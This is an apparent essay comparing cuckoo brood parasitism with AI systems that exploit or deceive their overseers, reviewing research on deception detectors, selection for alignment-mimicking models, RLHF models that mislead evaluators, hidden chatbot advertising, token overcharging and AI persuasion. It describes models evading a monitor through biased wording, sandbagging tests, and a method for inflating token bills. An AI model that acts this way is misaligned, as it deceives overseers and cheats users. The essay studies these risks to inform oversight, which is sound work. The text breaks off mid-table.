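A host that keeps a cuckoo's egg may be unable to recognise it, or may do better to keep it than to risk rejecting one of its own. An overseer who lets a manipulative output through could be in either position. Honest and manipulative outputs can look alike, so an overseer who judges by appearance will accept some manipulative outputs and reject some honest ones, and both errors do harm. The base rate of manipulation is also uncertain, because the overseer has to estimate it from detected cases.

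Selection favours AI misbehaviour that goes undetected, as it favours cuckoo eggs that closely match the host's. Developers retrain or withdraw AI systems when they notice misbehaviour, but may keep systems whose misbehaviour they miss.

### Six predictions

These predictions and the unattributed points about overseers that follow them are inferences from the bird research, not findings about AI. Each prediction should hold only under certain conditions.

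1. Overseers will rationally let rare exploitation through when false alarms are costly. Suppose one output in a thousand is manipulative, and a check flags 90 percent of manipulative outputs and 5 percent of honest ones. For every manipulative output it flags, it also flags about 55 honest ones. Throwing out everything it flags is worthwhile only if one missed manipulation does more than 55 times as much harm as losing an honest output. The prediction fails where a single miss could be disastrous, or where the overseer has another cheap way to check the flagged outputs.

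2. A private, independent standard will matter more than sharp eyes, provided that the imitation is very good and the AI system can't learn the standard. Drongos seem to owe most of their protection to the differences between females' eggs. An overseer's nearest equivalent to an egg signature may be an answer worked out before seeing the system's. Where the imitation is poorer, sharp eyes can do as well, as they seem to for red-faced cisticolas.

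3. Success at one checkpoint won't carry over to the next if the next requires a different cue. Many hosts that throw out good imitations of their eggs will feed a chick that looks nothing like their own. Similarly, an overseer who catches false claims in an AI agent's reports may not notice that the agent is using far more computing time than it needs. A good early check can even weaken a later one, by making exploitation so rare that suspicion is no longer worthwhile.

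4. Overseers will sometimes suspect exploitation and not act, when acting is difficult or the danger seems small. Some reed warblers at Llangorse hammered at a model egg and then kept it. If overseers behave like this, counting how often they intervene will understate how often they notice something wrong.

5. Overseers whose first experience is of exploitative output will take it as normal, if they have no independent examples to learn from. Honest examples may not help unless somebody labels them, because in Lotem's argument a host that learns from a mixed brood later accepts both kinds of chick. This prediction has the weakest support of the six. In the Nagano experiment, young warblers seemed to learn to accept foreign eggs but not to reject their own. That gives some reason to expect such overseers to tolerate exploitation, but not to expect them to reject honest work.

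6. Vigilance will fade when incidents become rare, if it takes effort and overseers judge the danger by the incidents they see. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen became much less strict as cuckoos declined. This was probably a sensible response, because their nests really were safer. But reports of AI incidents could also become rarer because exploitation has become harder to notice. Warblers can see that there are fewer cuckoos about even if they never catch a cuckoo's egg. An overseer without a separate sign of that kind could relax just as the checks stop working.

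### "Is this mine?" and "Does this serve me?"

An egg in a warbler's nest either is or isn't the warbler's own, but an overseer has to judge whether an output serves the principal, which depends on what the principal wants, what the alternatives were and what happens later. Identically worded advice to buy a particular insurance policy could be right for one customer and exploitative for another, so no template of honest-looking advice would separate the two cases. Unlike an egg, an output can also be partly exploitative, for example when a sound report contains one slanted recommendation.

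A female warbler also learns her template from eggs she laid herself. An overseer usually hasn't written any of the outputs, and may have learned what good work looks like from the system now under suspicion. This makes the private standard in the second prediction harder to obtain and the bad start in the fifth more likely.

*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) describes how a user could gradually lose an independent standard. In its scenario, a person can find something out from the world, which takes effort, or ask a chatbot, which is easy but less reliable. The more the person asks the chatbot, the less practised they become at finding things out themselves, so they ask it more often. Meanwhile, the chatbot adapts to the person, and its guesses become more plausible to them. The person can check those guesses only by going back to the world, which has become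 harder. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call the relationship parasitic when the machine gains information and the person is losing the ability to manage without the machine.

Hu-Bolz and Stovold turn the scenario into a simulated game between a user, a machine and an environment. Each has only two possible states, and the researchers chose how strongly each affects the others. The simulation can therefore clarify the idea, but it isn't evidence that real users lose their skills. Skill loss also has no close equivalent in the nest, since a warbler doesn't get worse at laying eggs by raising a cuckoo.

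### When the cheat is also useful

A user who discovers some exploitation by an AI system may still be better off keeping the system, unlike a warbler that has found a cuckoo's egg. In such cases, the cleaner wrasse in Scroll.in's article, which sometimes bites the fish it cleans, is a closer comparison than the cuckoo.

Suppose an AI assistant saves its user ten hours of work a month, but wastes two by steering the user towards products that its maker wants to sell. A user who notices still gains eight hours by keeping it. If the only alternative is no assistant, the user should keep it as long as it wastes less than ten hours. If a rival saves nine hours and wastes none, the user should keep it only if it wastes less than one. So how much exploitation a well-informed user accepts depends on how good the alternatives are, and someone who has forgotten how to work without an assistant will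 accept more.

This changes how we should read the fourth prediction. A user who notices exploitation and does nothing may still benefit overall or may have no other option, and knowing that the user noticed doesn't tell us which.

The comparison with cuckoos fits better where the exploited party gets nothing in return, as when an AI agent quietly diverts a company's money.

### A parasite that may understand its host

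*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a classification of animal deception that shows how AI could differ from a cuckoo. A cuckoo can deceive a warbler without knowing what the warbler will think, whereas an AI might deceive its overseers by predicting what they will think.

- Passive deception is built into the body, like a stick insect's camouflage. The insect can't stop doing it.
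- Conditioned deception is a response to circumstances that needs no understanding of anyone's beliefs. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door because this has got it into the garden before, not because it wants its owner to believe that it needs to go out.
- Tactical deception depends on what the deceiver expects its target to believe. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold, and would play differently against someone who never folds.

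A cuckoo's egg is an example of passive deception. Bronze-cuckoo chicks that change their calls in a thornbill's nest probably show conditioned deception. An AI system that did badly on a test because it expected a low score to get it released would be engaging in tactical deception.

A tactical deceiver could undermine the second prediction. Egg signatures work because a cuckoo can't change its egg to suit the nest. An AI system reads its overseer's instructions before it answers, so it may be able to work out what the overseer will check and fit its answer to that, as if a cuckoo could look at the clutch and then lay a matching egg.

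AI systems can also deceive in less sophisticated ways. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a language model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have been planning to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing that way, much as a cuckoo lineage acquires spotted eggs. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but say that further investigation is needed to tell.

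If the overseer introduced a new check, a habit that got past the old monitor might fail at once, just as a cuckoo's egg that mimics one host's eggs may be rejected by another host. But a system that understood what the overseer was looking for might adjust immediately, without further training.

It is also much harder to establish which outputs are deceptive than which eggs are foreign. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or a mate, and infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and its apparent beliefs can change with the wording of a prompt. Researchers who test a deception detector therefore often can't be sure that their examples show the kind of deception they want to detect.

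### No host breeds its cuckoo

Probably the most important difference between the two cases is that people choose which AI systems to build, train them, and decide which to keep, while a warbler has no such control over cuckoos. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this difference is.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that competition could give the most influential AI systems selfish tendencies. Natural selection needs variation, differences in reproductive success, and inheritance. Hendrycks argues that AI development has all three, because systems differ, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones.

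Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions are too weak to support the conclusion, since animal breeding meets them too. Breeders can produce docile dogs because they choose which dogs have puppies. AI developers have more control, because they can redesign a system instead of waiting for a useful mutation, and can copy ideas from competitors. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could become dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

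*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that developers select AI systems for usefulness, which tends to make them submissive and sycophantic rather than exploitative. But sycophancy may still be a problem for an overseer, because a system that produces whatever pleases the overseer will tend to pass any check that relies on the overseer's impression of the work.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody sets the selection criteria. They are less confident that breeders will stay in control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, reports their objection that people breed domestic animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't make the animals harder to manage, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence. Human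 control depends on people being more intelligent than what they control. Müller and colleagues also expect any imperfect attempt to contain evolving AI to favour the systems that can get round it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability in one task needn't bring a wish to dominate, but a chess program has never had to persuade anyone that its work is honest. He also argues that deception puts an AI system at a disadvantage, because laboratories respond by training the deception out of later versions. That is true of the deception they detect, but if some goes undetected, the same retraining could leave systems that deceive in ways the laboratories can't see.

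*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invokes the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This argument concerns what to do under uncertainty and doesn't establish how likely the danger is.

Control over breeding also protects the breeder more than anyone else. A company could breed an assistant that serves the company very well at its users' expense. Boudry accepts that companies may select AI systems for how well they hold attention, but attributes the harm to human intentions, not evolution. A user whose time the assistant wastes is harmed either way, so for that user the company and its assistant together are in the cuckoo's position.

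### Breeding for the appearance of alignment

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines how breeders could end up with mimicry without wanting it. The simulated AI models carry "beliefs". Each belief has a true value to the world and an alignment signal, which is its effect on the model's score on an alignment test. Models with higher scores contribute more to the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if it does harm but improves the score.

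If the two measures follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

where ρ is the correlation between the signal and the true value. With a useless test, for which ρ is zero, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive. At a correlation of 0.8, about 10 percent still are, and only a perfect correlation brings the share to zero.

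When the test was useless (ρ = 0), selection raised the deceptive share to about 35 percent by the end of the simulations, because it removed beliefs that scored badly, including good ones, and kept harmful beliefs that scored well. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained.

In a further set of simulations, Eicher drew the beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10 percent came from the deceptive cluster, 32 percent of beliefs were deceptive at the end. Comparing these two figures probably overstates the increase, because the neutral cluster also contains some deceptive beliefs from the start. Its beliefs are only slightly beneficial on average, so some must be slightly harmful, and harmful beliefs that improve the score count as deceptive.

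Eicher also tried several ways of improving the process and compared each with leaving it unchanged:

| Change | True value | Deceptive share | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that adapt to target common deceptive beliefs | Fell by 0.060 | No clear benefit | No significant change |
| Evaluators that get better at recognising true value | Rose by 0.048 (not quite significant) | Fell by 4.4 percentage points | Fell by 0.101 |
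| Both, with random changes between generations | Rose by 0.122 | Fell by 8.7 percentage points | No significant change |

Eicher concludes that no single change is enough, but the simulations didn't test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary. A lower test score may not be a real loss if it fell only because the evaluators stopped rewarding harmful beliefs.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each gets. Suppose evaluators award up to ten points for useful work and up to three for work that only looks useful. If a system can combine any amount of one with any amount of the other, it must be as deceptive as possible, as well as as useful as possible, to reach the top score of 13. Harris proves that selection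 leads to the top score if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a copy of itself that will only ever make more copies. Those copies keep each improvement from being lost.

The result assumes that usefulness and deception are independent and that their rewards add together. If deceiving evaluators made a system much worse at its work, the highest-scoring system might be an honest one. Harris suggests that scoring a system by objective criteria instead of human judgment could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, although the system might still find ways to cheat on the criteria.

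Neither study involves real AI models. *Evolving Deception* (2026) comes closer, with AI agents that revise their own strategies as they compete in a simulated bidding arena. It reports that competition makes deceptive strategies appear, intensify and stabilise. This supports the idea that competition can reward deception, but agents bidding against one another face different pressures from a model in a developer's safety tests.

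The speed of any such selection is also uncertain. In the model from *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), selection favours the type of AI that multiplies fastest, but it may take many human generations if that type starts out rare or has only a small advantage. The alignment people observe early on could therefore differ considerably from the alignment that selection eventually sustains.

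Control over breeding therefore probably doesn't remove the mimicry problem. Breeders can select only for what they can measure. If harmful systems score well, breeding from the best scorers can produce good imitations of an aligned system, even if nobody intends this and there is no outside parasite.

People have other advantages over birds, however, because they can examine an AI system's written reasoning and internal workings. Smith and colleagues report that the most sophisticated deception they knew of in 2025 still relied on reasoning the model wrote out, but they warn that later models might hide their reasoning or not need to write it out.

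People can also pool evidence and make rules. If one output in a thousand is exploitative, an overseer who reads 200 a year will encounter about one case every five years. Together, a thousand such overseers will encounter about 200 cases a year, and they can compare the ones they notice. Reed warblers learn from their neighbours' alarm calls, but they can't keep records or penalise the cuckoo that laid the egg.

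Pooling has a disadvantage if all overseers adopt the same checklist, because a system that learns to pass one overseer's check will then pass them all. Similarly, if all drongos laid identical eggs, a cuckoo egg that matched one drongo's eggs would match every drongo's.

### Do AI personas evolve as parasites do?

*Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 essay, applies parasitology to a different kind of exploitation. "Spiral personas" are characters that chatbots adopt, often with mystical talk of spirals and recursion, and that seem to spread between users and AI models. Some users post text from their conversations online, where other people or models pick it up. The essay argues that the parasite is the copied pattern of information and the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it spreads at the user's expense.

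On this view, how much harm a pattern does should depend on how it spreads. A persona that depends on one user coming back for months can't persist if it harms that user too much. A pattern that spreads through public posts depends on the user only for long enough to write them, and one that gets into the training data of future models depends on the user even less. The essay predicts that different strains will specialise in different ways of spreading, and that harder-to-detect versions will appear within months if developers suppress the personas. Three parasitologists who read it found it broadly sensible as parasitology.

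The essay uses the cuckoo as an example of a generalist that exploits many hosts. The common cuckoo is a generalist as a species, but its lineages specialise in particular hosts, and this specialisation drives the contest between mimicry and detection. An AI model used by thousands of people is more like a generalist, unless it can adapt to each person during a conversation.

The essay lists several ways the comparison could fail. Patterns of text can combine freely, so strains may not stay distinct. AI models can reason about what works, which biological parasites can't. Developers replace models every few months and control the environment in which the personas spread.

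Some commenters on the essay think that these differences are decisive. One argues that AI models don't evolve by natural selection, because training adjusts a model's weights directly and copying those weights introduces no errors for selection to act on. Another attributes the personas to training that rewarded one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, for responses that users liked. This commenter's impression, which isn't based on a count, is that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers once that model was gone. That would be surprising if the personas could easily move to other models.

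A third commenter points out that an AI system could improve a persuasive message by predicting how people will respond, without waiting for selection. The essay's author replies that the process may be more like cultural evolution, in which people adopt practices that work without knowing why. The author expects selection to account for much of the improvement but is very unsure.

According to the essay, if the personas still had much the same style and kind of user in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. If individual personas spread by several routes at once, that would count against the parasite comparison.

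The six predictions about overseers require exploitative outputs to resemble honest ones, whether the resemblance comes from selection, training or deliberate planning. But its source does affect how the exploitation would respond to a new defence. If personas evolve, better detection should lead to better camouflage even if no developer wants it, but if they are a product of how one company trained one model, changing the training could be enough to end them.

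## Do people notice when AI systems manipulate them or take too much?

Financial losses are the easiest to measure, because researchers can compare the price a person got with the price they could have got. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes such a comparison, from a market for second-hand goods that the AI company ran among its staff in December 2025.

Sixty-nine employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. AI agents then advertised the goods on the office messaging system, haggled and closed deals without consulting the people they represented. In two of the four copies of the market, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only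 one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and the participants didn't learn which until the end.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, completed about two fewer deals on average than people with Opus. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

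In a survey afterwards, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.345).

This is weaker evidence than it seems that people don't notice when their agent does worse. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus results for the difference to be statistically significant. If 70 percent of people prefer a better agent's results, a sample this size would produce a significant result only about half the time. The fairness ratings are also ambiguous. If one end of the scale stood for the buyer and the other for the seller, complaints from Haiku's buyers and Haiku's sellers would have cancelled out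 in the average. The losses were also small. Each person took part in about five deals in the real market, so at roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have lost someone about $14 over the week, not counting deals it failed to make.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and nobody was exploiting them. Haiku was loyal to the people it represented, but they lost money because it was a weaker agent. A disloyal agent that gave away the same few dollars would have produced much the same list of deals, and I expect users would miss that loss too.

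The result counts slightly against the second prediction, that an independent standard will matter more than keen perception. Participants had the results of all four markets in front of them when they answered the survey, so they could see what other agents had got for the same goods. Customers would not normally have this information, and it seems to have made little difference. Perhaps few participants compared the lists item by item.

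### Bills that a user can't check

Customers who pay for an AI model by the token have no such list to compare. Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) treats the customer as the principal and the company that runs the model as the agent.

There is usually more than one way to split a text into tokens. If a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", a dishonest provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the word. The customer receives the same text and doesn't see how the model produced it.

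Misreporting tokens would be harder if providers had to publish each token's probability, because customers could then object to splits that the model would almost never produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, which means no known efficient method always works. But a provider can cheat without finding the longest one, and the researchers wrote a simple program that does this. It splits a few tokens further, checks whether the result is still plausible, and reports the true tokens if it isn't.

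Let m be the number of extra tokens, P(m) the chance that the altered version passes the check, r the price of a token and c what it costs the provider to run the check. Cheating is profitable when

P(m) × m × r > c.

Each extra token brings in more money but makes the whole version less likely to pass. The extra revenue therefore rises with m at first and then falls, so a provider that wants to avoid suspicion earns the most by cheating moderately.

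The amount the program can overcharge depends on the check. The study's check assumes that the model picks each token from the most likely candidates, which together account for a share p of the probability. A lower p rules out more ways of splitting the text into tokens. With a small Llama model answering 600 prompts, the program could overcharge by up to 11.2 percent when p was 0.99, 1.8 percent when it was 0.95 and 0.28 percent when it was 0.90. The model was set to produce unusually varied output, which makes overcharging easier. An overcharge of 11 percent would let a provider advertise a price 10 percent below an honest rival's and still earn as much from each answer.

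This shows that the fraud is possible, not that any provider commits it. Artola Velasco and colleagues also cite research on two related frauds. A provider could pad the hidden reasoning that some models do before they answer, or run a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for.

Token billing fits the third prediction, that success at one checkpoint won't carry over to another that needs a different cue. A customer could verify every sentence of an answer and still not know whether the provider reported the token count honestly. Charging by the character would remove the incentive to misreport tokens, since customers can count characters themselves.

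### Advertising inside the answer

Hidden advertising leaves something in the text for a user to notice. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that guessed users' interests from what they typed and worked a suitable product into its answers. In AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), the researchers give the example that a request for quick weeknight dinners could come from a working parent.

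In one study, researchers asked 179 people to do everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, one that hid advertisements in its answers, or one that did the same but showed a "Sponsored" link beside those answers. The participants thought the study was about chatbots' personalities. In the groups shown advertisements, between 67 and 88 percent noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One person writing a story with the chatbot noticed that it mentioned Marvel but thought the mention was simply relevant. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it.

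People can notice a product without detecting the advertisement, so treating everyone who remembered a brand as having detected it would greatly overestimate detection. Users' satisfaction was also a poor guide to whether they had detected the advertising. Participants rated the version that combined the stronger of two models with unlabelled advertisements as the most credible and helpful. Once they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive. The study had only about 30 people in each group, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

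### A biased adviser in a bookshop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured detection in a much larger experiment. In it, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse on average than the others.

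Some participants used a search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models of the time. The chatbot either listed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally, or followed instructions to persuade people to choose them. One persuasive version also had instructions to hide what it was doing. Another came with a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and a label on each of those books.

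Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
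| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

People missed the bias mostly because they didn't suspect any. Only 22.3 percent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported bias, but 80.1 percent of the books that group named were the right ones. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6 percent reported bias, and 68.0 percent of the books they named were right. Judging from the scores, about 10 percent reported bias when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, so hidden persuasion made people little more suspicious than ordinary placement did.

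Those who became suspicious without prompting may have been the most observant, so the others might not all have identified the sponsored books even if they had been looking. The warning and labels raised detection, but most people still scored poorly. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some saw the labels but didn't connect them to the way the chatbot was talking.

The totals also put a lower limit on how many people the chatbot influenced without their noticing. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over neutral listing, but only 22 percent reported bias, so it must have swayed at least 12 percent of participants who didn't report any. For the hidden version, the increase was 14 points and 15 percent reported bias, so everyone it swayed could have been among those who reported bias.

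Hiding the persuasion made it much less effective, because the chatbot personalised its pitch less and wrote more about the other books. A seller that didn't fear complaints would do better not to hide the persuasion, while one that would lose its customers if they found out might accept fewer sales to raise less suspicion.

The chatbots influenced people largely by underselling the alternatives. The tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were describing other books flatly and adding caveats to their descriptions, though the researchers didn't vary these tactics experimentally, so the link may not be causal. This sort of bias is hard to see in any one description because a reader would need to know what a fair account of the other books looked like, which is the kind of independent standard that the second prediction calls for. The researchers asked participants not to look the books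 up elsewhere, so people might detect the bias more often in ordinary shopping.

People also had little reason to be careful. After choosing, they could swap their book for one dollar, and about two thirds did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Someone choosing a pension might examine the advice more closely.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

The researchers told the bookshop chatbot to persuade, but ordinary training can also make a model more misleading unintentionally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, rewards a model for answers people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this method makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

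Researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward systems, one based on people's judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

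| | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's outputs were barely more correct than before. The evaluators didn't know which model they were judging, so they had no reason to be more lenient with the trained one. They also spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Its wrong outputs must therefore have become harder to tell from right ones, as a cuckoo's eggs become harder to tell from the host's when they evolve to resemble them.

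With the specific reward, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin. This rise is much larger than the rise in approval, so if correctness hardly changed, the evaluators must also have been rejecting more of the correct answers. Both kinds of error rose, as they did in the paper wasps with a parasite in their colony.

The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. They wrote three to five tests that the model had never seen, and some of its incorrect programs passed all of them.

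This shows a gap in the second prediction. The evaluators' tests were private, but people in a hurry tend to write similar, simple tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing the simplest ones. The tests therefore had the same weakness as a shared checklist.

Both models were tiny by current standards, and Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward to imitate hurried evaluators. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more correct and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. The problem therefore came from what the training rewarded rather than from training itself.

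Later experiments used more capable models and far more people, but mostly studied deliberate persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking to an AI model changed people's political opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a message it had written. In one of its studies, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters, among others, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much for a charity as the canvassers did. Human experts could match an AI system only after coaching, and only when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply quickly,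 which also makes it harder to check that information during the conversation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most persuasion experiments, the researchers choose the subject of conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people only when the subject came up naturally. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose. Another group had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

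Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

We can't infer from such a small change of opinion how many people noticed the manipulation. Users who noticed it, users who found the chatbot unconvincing and users who never mentioned the policy would all look the same in these figures. But the result makes inattention seem more sensible. Under the first prediction, overseers rationally allow some exploitation when checking for it does more harm than good. Checking every conversation for a 1-point effect would rarely be worth one user's time, though it might be worthwhile for a society, since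 1 point can decide a close election.

A study of this length could also test the fifth prediction, that people come to accept a biased chatbot as normal, and the sixth, that they become less vigilant when they rarely see bias, but not with attitude scores alone.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models changed people's views when instructed to argue for a side, but had no measurable effect when they gave information with whatever political lean they already had.

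Covert steering had a much larger effect in the bookshop, where even the hidden version raised sponsored choices by 14 points. This may be because people choosing a book have asked for advice, have to decide at once and probably have no firm opinion about most of the titles. By contrast, someone using a chatbot for other things already has a view of economic policy and may hardly mention it in eight weeks.

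Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. This is a good reason not to assume that laboratory effects carry over. The argument is weaker for covert persuasion, because people who don't notice it can't report it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyse one public attempt at covert persuasion, a discontinued experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts debated users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView.

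### Knowing about it and going along

Some people know that an AI system is trying to influence them and still do what it is steering them toward. In the bookshop experiment, 55.5 percent of those who had received a warning and could see the labels chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent without a warning, but the difference could be due to chance. When participants later learned which books were sponsored and could reconsider, only about one in seven of those who had kept a book from a persuasive chatbot changed their minds.

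Warnings had as little effect in an experiment on conspiracy theories, *Just the Facts* (2026). Participants talked to an AI model that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Those who knew beforehand that it would try to persuade them still lowered their belief by 9.1 points on average, and the warning made no detectable difference. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes a similar result among more than 1,500 Americans. Most believed the label on a message about public policy, but it didn't make the message less persuasive. (Not every attempt has failed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief intervention can help.)

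People may even resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and others thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI system can't change its position, so they see little point in arguing with it.

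These results resemble the fourth prediction, that overseers will sometimes suspect exploitation and not act. But most of these people had no strong reason to act. The sponsored books were as good as the others, and in *Just the Facts* the AI model was arguing against conspiracy theories, so listening to it probably helped people. They were in much the same position as the warblers at Llangorse, which could safely keep an odd egg because there were no cuckoos. A proper test would need people who knew that the influence was harming them and could easily stop it.

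Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied a case closer to harm. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People whose model promoted the conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against it. They seem not to have noticed the manipulation, which is further evidence that users' approval is a poor sign of honest work.

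When the researchers later corrected what the model had said, the increase in belief disappeared, so these participants did act on evidence of manipulation once they had it. The correction may have worked when most of the warnings didn't because a correction gives people specific reasons to reject what they heard, while a warning or label only alerts them that someone may be trying to influence them. No single experiment here compared corrections with warnings.

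## What would help people detect exploitation by AI systems?

A warning about manipulation may make people better at picking out the manipulative parts of an AI system's output, or it may just make them trust all of it less. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these effects by treating oversight as signal detection, as biologists do with egg rejection. An overseer's sensitivity is how well they can detect errors. Their response bias is how readily they report an error on a given amount of evidence, much like a host's acceptance threshold.

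In the usual form of the theory, H is the share of manipulative outputs that the overseer rejects and F is the share of honest outputs they reject. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, and bias, c, are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

An overseer who rejects 80 percent of manipulative outputs and 20 percent of honest ones has a d′ of about 1.7. After a warning, the same person might reject 93 percent and 41 percent. They would catch more manipulation but also reject about twice as many honest outputs, and their d′ would still be about 1.7.

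Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, which an overseer can detect only after choosing a standard of fairness. Detecting exploitation also requires a standard, because the overseer has to know what the principal would accept.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) groups the influences on an overseer into those of the task, the system and the person. Most of the examples in the table come from that paper. Some influences could belong in both columns.

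| | Mainly affects sensitivity | Mainly affects the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the relevant information arrives in time and in one place | How rare problems are, and how much harm each kind of error does |
| System | Whether the interface makes important signs easy to notice | Whether the system recommends an answer or leaves the question open |
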